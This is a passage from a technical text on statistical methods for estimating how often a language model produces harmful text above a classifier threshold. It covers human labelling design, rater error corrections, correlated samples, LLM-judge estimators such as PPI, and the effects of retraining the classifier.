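In the running example, people can read a good share of the about 2,018 final-level samples, and the fraction they label harmful estimates the precision. Multiplying that fraction by the exceedance probability estimates the probability that a text is harmful and scores above the final level. The numbers in this section are invented or calculated for illustration unless a source is named.

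### A labelling plan

Researchers should write down what counts as harmful before anyone reads a sample. Otherwise a rater who has just read 150 harmless crime stories may stretch the definition until one of them fits. The definition also has to be independent of the classifier. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines an offensive output as one that its classifier scores above zero. Under that definition the classifier cannot be wrong, so human labelling would not reveal any errors.

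The texts to be labelled should be drawn at random from the final-level samples, because choosing them by score can bias the estimate of precision. Suppose 18 of 2,000 samples are harmful, a precision of 0.9%. Labelling only the 200 highest-scoring samples would give an estimate of 9% if all 18 were among them, and zero if none were.

Raters should not see the scores. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended items that are not in the catalogue, acknowledges that showing the automatic judge's verdict on the labelling form drew raters towards it. Mixing in ordinary texts also helps, because raters who know that every text has a high score may expect harm. At a harm probability of 10⁻⁸, practically every ordinary text that a rater flags is a mistake, so these flags give a first measure of rater error.

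Several raters should label each text, with a rule for settling disagreements fixed in advance. If three raters each flag 1% of harmless texts and their errors are independent, a majority vote flags only 0.03%. But the vote still flags 1% if all three misread the same texts, for example by mistaking quoted hate speech for the writer's own views.

High agreement between raters, as between classifiers, does not mean that they are right. Suppose 0.9% of the texts are harmful, and each of two raters recognises 90% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, they agree on 97.9% of texts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.40. If they instead wrongly flag the same harmless texts, agreement rises to 99.8% and kappa to 0.95, although neither rater is more accurate.

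Some texts will remain doubtful. Röttger and colleagues dropped such sentences from *HateCheck*, which is reasonable for a test set, but dropping them from an estimate changes the event being estimated. It is better to report two figures, one that counts the doubtful texts as harmful and one that does not.

### From labels to a probability

Suppose a run gives an exceedance probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and raters find 2 harmful texts in a random 200. The estimated probability of harm above the level is

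1.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 2/200 = 10⁻⁸.

Because the count is only two, the exact 95% binomial interval for the precision is wide, from 0.12% to 3.6%. The interval for harm therefore runs from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, and its upper end is about 30 times its lower end.

If the true precision is 0.9%, about one in six random samples of 200 texts will contain no harmful text. Such a sample is still useful because it puts a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the precision. The corresponding bound on the probability of harmful text above the level is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, about a seventieth of the exceedance probability that an analyst without labels would have reported.

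The interval above treats the exceedance probability as known. A simple way to include its uncertainty is to calculate a 97.5% interval for each factor, then multiply the two lower limits together and the two upper limits together. If both intervals are valid, the resulting interval covers the true product at least 95% of the time. With a relative standard error of 20% for the splitting estimate, it runs from 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁸. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the usual error bar for a splitting run does not account for lineages that the run has lost.

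### Texts that share an ancestor

The binomial interval also assumes that the 200 texts are independent, but texts copied from a common ancestor are correlated. Suppose the texts come from five lineages of 40 each, and the correlation between the labels of any two texts in a lineage is 0.2. At a precision of 1%, a text then has about a 21% chance of being harmful if another text from its lineage is harmful.

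Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of texts per lineage and ρ the correlation within a lineage. Here that is

200 / (1 + 39 × 0.2) = 200 / 8.8 ≈ 23.

The 200 labels therefore carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. An approximate interval for an estimated precision of 1% runs from almost zero to 17%, and the upper end for the probability of harm rises from 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

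Labelling more texts from the same five lineages barely helps. As the number of labels per lineage grows, the effective number of independent texts rises towards a limit equal to the number of lineages divided by ρ, which is 5/0.2 = 25.

Spreading the labels out works much better:

| Lineages | Labels per lineage | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 23 |
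| 50 | 4 | 200 | 125 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 167 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

A single run may not have 100 surviving lineages. If one lineage fills 90% of the batch, a label from it must count for 90% of the estimate, so labelling one text per lineage and weighting them equally would give the wrong answer. Making several independent runs and labelling a few texts from each solves this.

The analyst should multiply the exceedance probability by the harmful share separately for each run, then average the products. Suppose one run gives an exceedance probability of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ with no harmful texts, and another gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with 2% harmful. The average of the products is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Averaging the two factors first and then multiplying gives 10⁻⁸, which is too low because the run with the higher harmful share also had the larger exceedance probability.

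The spread of the products across runs also reflects lost lineages, but a few runs may all lose the same rare lineage. In the earlier example, at least nine runs in ten lost every technical explanation, so the chance that at least one of ten runs keeps any technical explanations is at most 65%.

### When raters make mistakes

At low precision, a small rate of false alarms among raters has a large effect. If they recognise every harmful text but also call 1% of harmless texts harmful, a true precision of 0.9% appears as

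0.009 + 0.991 × 0.01 = 1.9%,

and the estimate of harm doubles. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, reverses this calculation. It needs the raters' sensitivity (another word for recall) and specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate):

corrected share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a flagged share of 1.89%, a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 1, this gives 0.9% again.

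Someone has to measure the two rates on calibration texts whose true labels are known, for instance because an expert panel has examined them at length. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share θ as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the flagged share of n texts, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless texts and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones. When θ is 0.9%, the factor θ² makes errors in the sensitivity almost irrelevant, while errors in the specificity count nearly in full. With 200 labelled texts and 500 harmless calibration texts, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, more than the precision itself.

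Lee, Zeng and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration texts between harmful and harmless ones. If raters recognise 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, the rule gives about 17 harmless texts for every harmful one.

The correction fails when the specificity is poorly known. If the true specificity is 0.99 but the estimate from the calibration texts is 0.98, the corrected precision in the example is −0.1%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

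The harmless calibration texts must also resemble the harmless texts at the final level, because ordinary texts are easier to label correctly. If raters wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary texts but 1% of the crime stories and quotations that splitting has selected, a correction based on ordinary texts gives a precision of 1.8% and removes almost none of the error.

### Extending the labels with a model judge

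Ten runs like the one in the example would supply about 20,000 final-level texts. People might label 500 of them, and a language model could label them all. The Rogan–Gladen correction applies here too, with the model in place of the raters and the human labels treated as the truth.

An alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), takes the share of all texts that the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average error on the texts with human labels. It does not estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge flags 4.8% of the 20,000 texts. Among the 500 that people also label, the judge flags 27 (5.4%) and people call 4 harmful (0.8%). The PPI estimate is 4.8% − (5.4% − 0.8%) = 0.2%.

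Human labels alone would have given 0.8%. The estimates differ because the judge happened to flag slightly more of the labelled texts (5.4%) than of the whole collection (4.8%). A variant called PPI++ reduces this noise by multiplying the difference between the two flag rates by a factor λ, which is small when the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels. With λ = 0.16, it gives 0.8% + 0.16 × (4.8% − 5.4%) = 0.7%.

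In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variances of these estimators for large samples and prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their proof assumes that texts are chosen for human labelling at random, independently of either label. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, calculated from their formulas for a true precision of 0.9% and a judge that recognises 90% of harmful texts. The calculation assumes that the texts are independent and the human labels are correct.

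| Harmless final-level texts that the judge flags | Human labels only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 0.2% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

With the weaker judge, two of the corrections give worse estimates than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ improves the estimate only about as much as 80 extra human labels would. The better judge helps more than a thousand extra labels would, but its false-positive rate of 0.2% is hard to achieve on texts that another classifier has already misclassified.

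Lee, Zeng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the Rogan–Gladen correction, given unlimited judged texts, with a direct estimate that uses the same number of human labels. The correction has the greatest advantage when half of the texts are positive. By their formula, at a precision of 0.9%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 99.1% on both before the correction beats the direct estimate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to help, even though that task is much more balanced. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

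#### When the corrections fail

PPI++ has to estimate λ from the human labels, which is difficult when there are few. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can then do worse than human labels alone. In one of its experiments with 20 labels, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, largely fixed the intervals.

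The failure is more extreme when harm is so rare that the human labels include no harmful text. Their estimated correlation with the judge's verdicts is then zero, so λ is zero and PPI++ estimates the precision as exactly zero. The usual standard error formula also gives zero, so an analyst should use the exact binomial bound instead.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the share of positives differs between the labelled texts and the texts under evaluation, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both conditions can fail at once in splitting, because labels from a lower level come from texts with a different share of positives, and the harmless texts at the final level are harder for the judge to classify.

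Comparing two language models is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines calibrating a judge on one model's answers and applying the correction to another's. The key quantity is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, sharing the calibration produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, so the better model appeared worse. Researchers who compare two models' rates of harm should therefore collect separate labels for each.

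Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a correction, because the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows as 1/J². When precision is very low, the correction can be unreliable even if J is high. The weaker judge in the table has a J of 0.86, but the standard error of its correction is larger than the precision being estimated.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This restriction adds a small bias but makes the estimate less noisy. On a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, and by more than 30% in a version that treats texts separately according to the judge's confidence.

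Their analysis confirms that the false-positive rate matters most when failures are rare. At a precision of 0.9%, a one-percentage-point error in the assumed false-positive rate biases the result about 110 times as much as the same error in the assumed sensitivity. The ranges can also be misleading when harm is very rare. If the human labels include no harmful text, the method's standard range for the judge's sensitivity is 12.5% to 87.5%. This range comes entirely from the prior and excludes the 90% sensitivity of the judge in the table.

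For a release decision, a yes-or-no test may be enough. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit α on the true failure rate into a limit on the share that the judge flags,

false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × α.

Suppose a developer requires the probability of harm above the level to be less than 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the exceedance probability is 10⁻⁶, the precision must be below 2%. For a judge that flags 90% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones, the flagged share must be clearly below 2.8%. If the judge's true false-positive rate is 0.2%, the correct limit is 2.0%, and a developer using the 2.8% limit could approve a model that fails the requirement.

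### Harm below the final level

Labels from the final level give no information about the missed mass. The sum over score bands could include it, but only if people find harmful texts in the lower bands. Suppose they read 1,000 texts from the band that holds 0.9 of the probability and find none. The 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3/1,000, so the bound on harm in that band is

0.9 × 0.003 = 2.7 × 10⁻³.

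This is 270,000 times the probability of harm in the running example. To rule out a missed mass of 10⁻⁸ in that band, labellers would have to label about 270 million texts without finding a harmful one or making a mistake.

The bands just below the final level need fewer labels. The nearest one has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶, so 1,000 independent labels with no harmful text among them would bound its contribution to the probability of harm at 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, and 2,700 would bound it at about 10⁻⁸. The next band down would need 27,000 labels for the 10⁻⁸ bound.

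Human labels can support an estimate of the probability of harm above the final level, and perhaps in the band or two below it. Treating that estimate as the total probability of harm still requires assuming that the lower bands add little to the total.

### Retraining the classifier on its errors

Labelling 200 texts may produce 198 confirmed false positives, which are good examples for retraining the classifier. But the retrained classifier scores texts differently, so the texts above its final level form a different event, and neither the old exceedance probability nor the old precision applies to it.

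Rescoring the stored samples does not solve this. Suppose the retrained classifier rejects 95% of the old false positives and keeps all the harmful texts. The estimates from the stored samples are then a false-positive mass of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and a precision of 15%. But the new classifier may also give high scores to safety warnings about household chemicals, which the old one scored too low to reach the final level. If these warnings have a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the true exceedance probability is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and the precision is 2.5%. The stored final-level samples contain none of the warnings because the old run discarded them, so finding them requires a fresh run guided by the new score.

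The samples from the fresh run also need new labels. A classifier trained on 198 crime stories may score those stories correctly but still misjudge similar ones, so testing it on the same stories would overstate its precision.

Retraining can also increase the missed mass. If almost all the crime stories in the training data are harmless, the classifier may learn to give low scores to any crime story, including one that contains usable instructions for causing harm. The definition of harm has not changed, so the estimates of harm from the old and new runs should agree if both classifiers catch nearly all of it. A clear fall in the estimate after retraining suggests that the new classifier misses harmful texts that the old one caught. But with only two harmful texts in each labelled sample, the intervals are too wide to reveal even a threefold fall.
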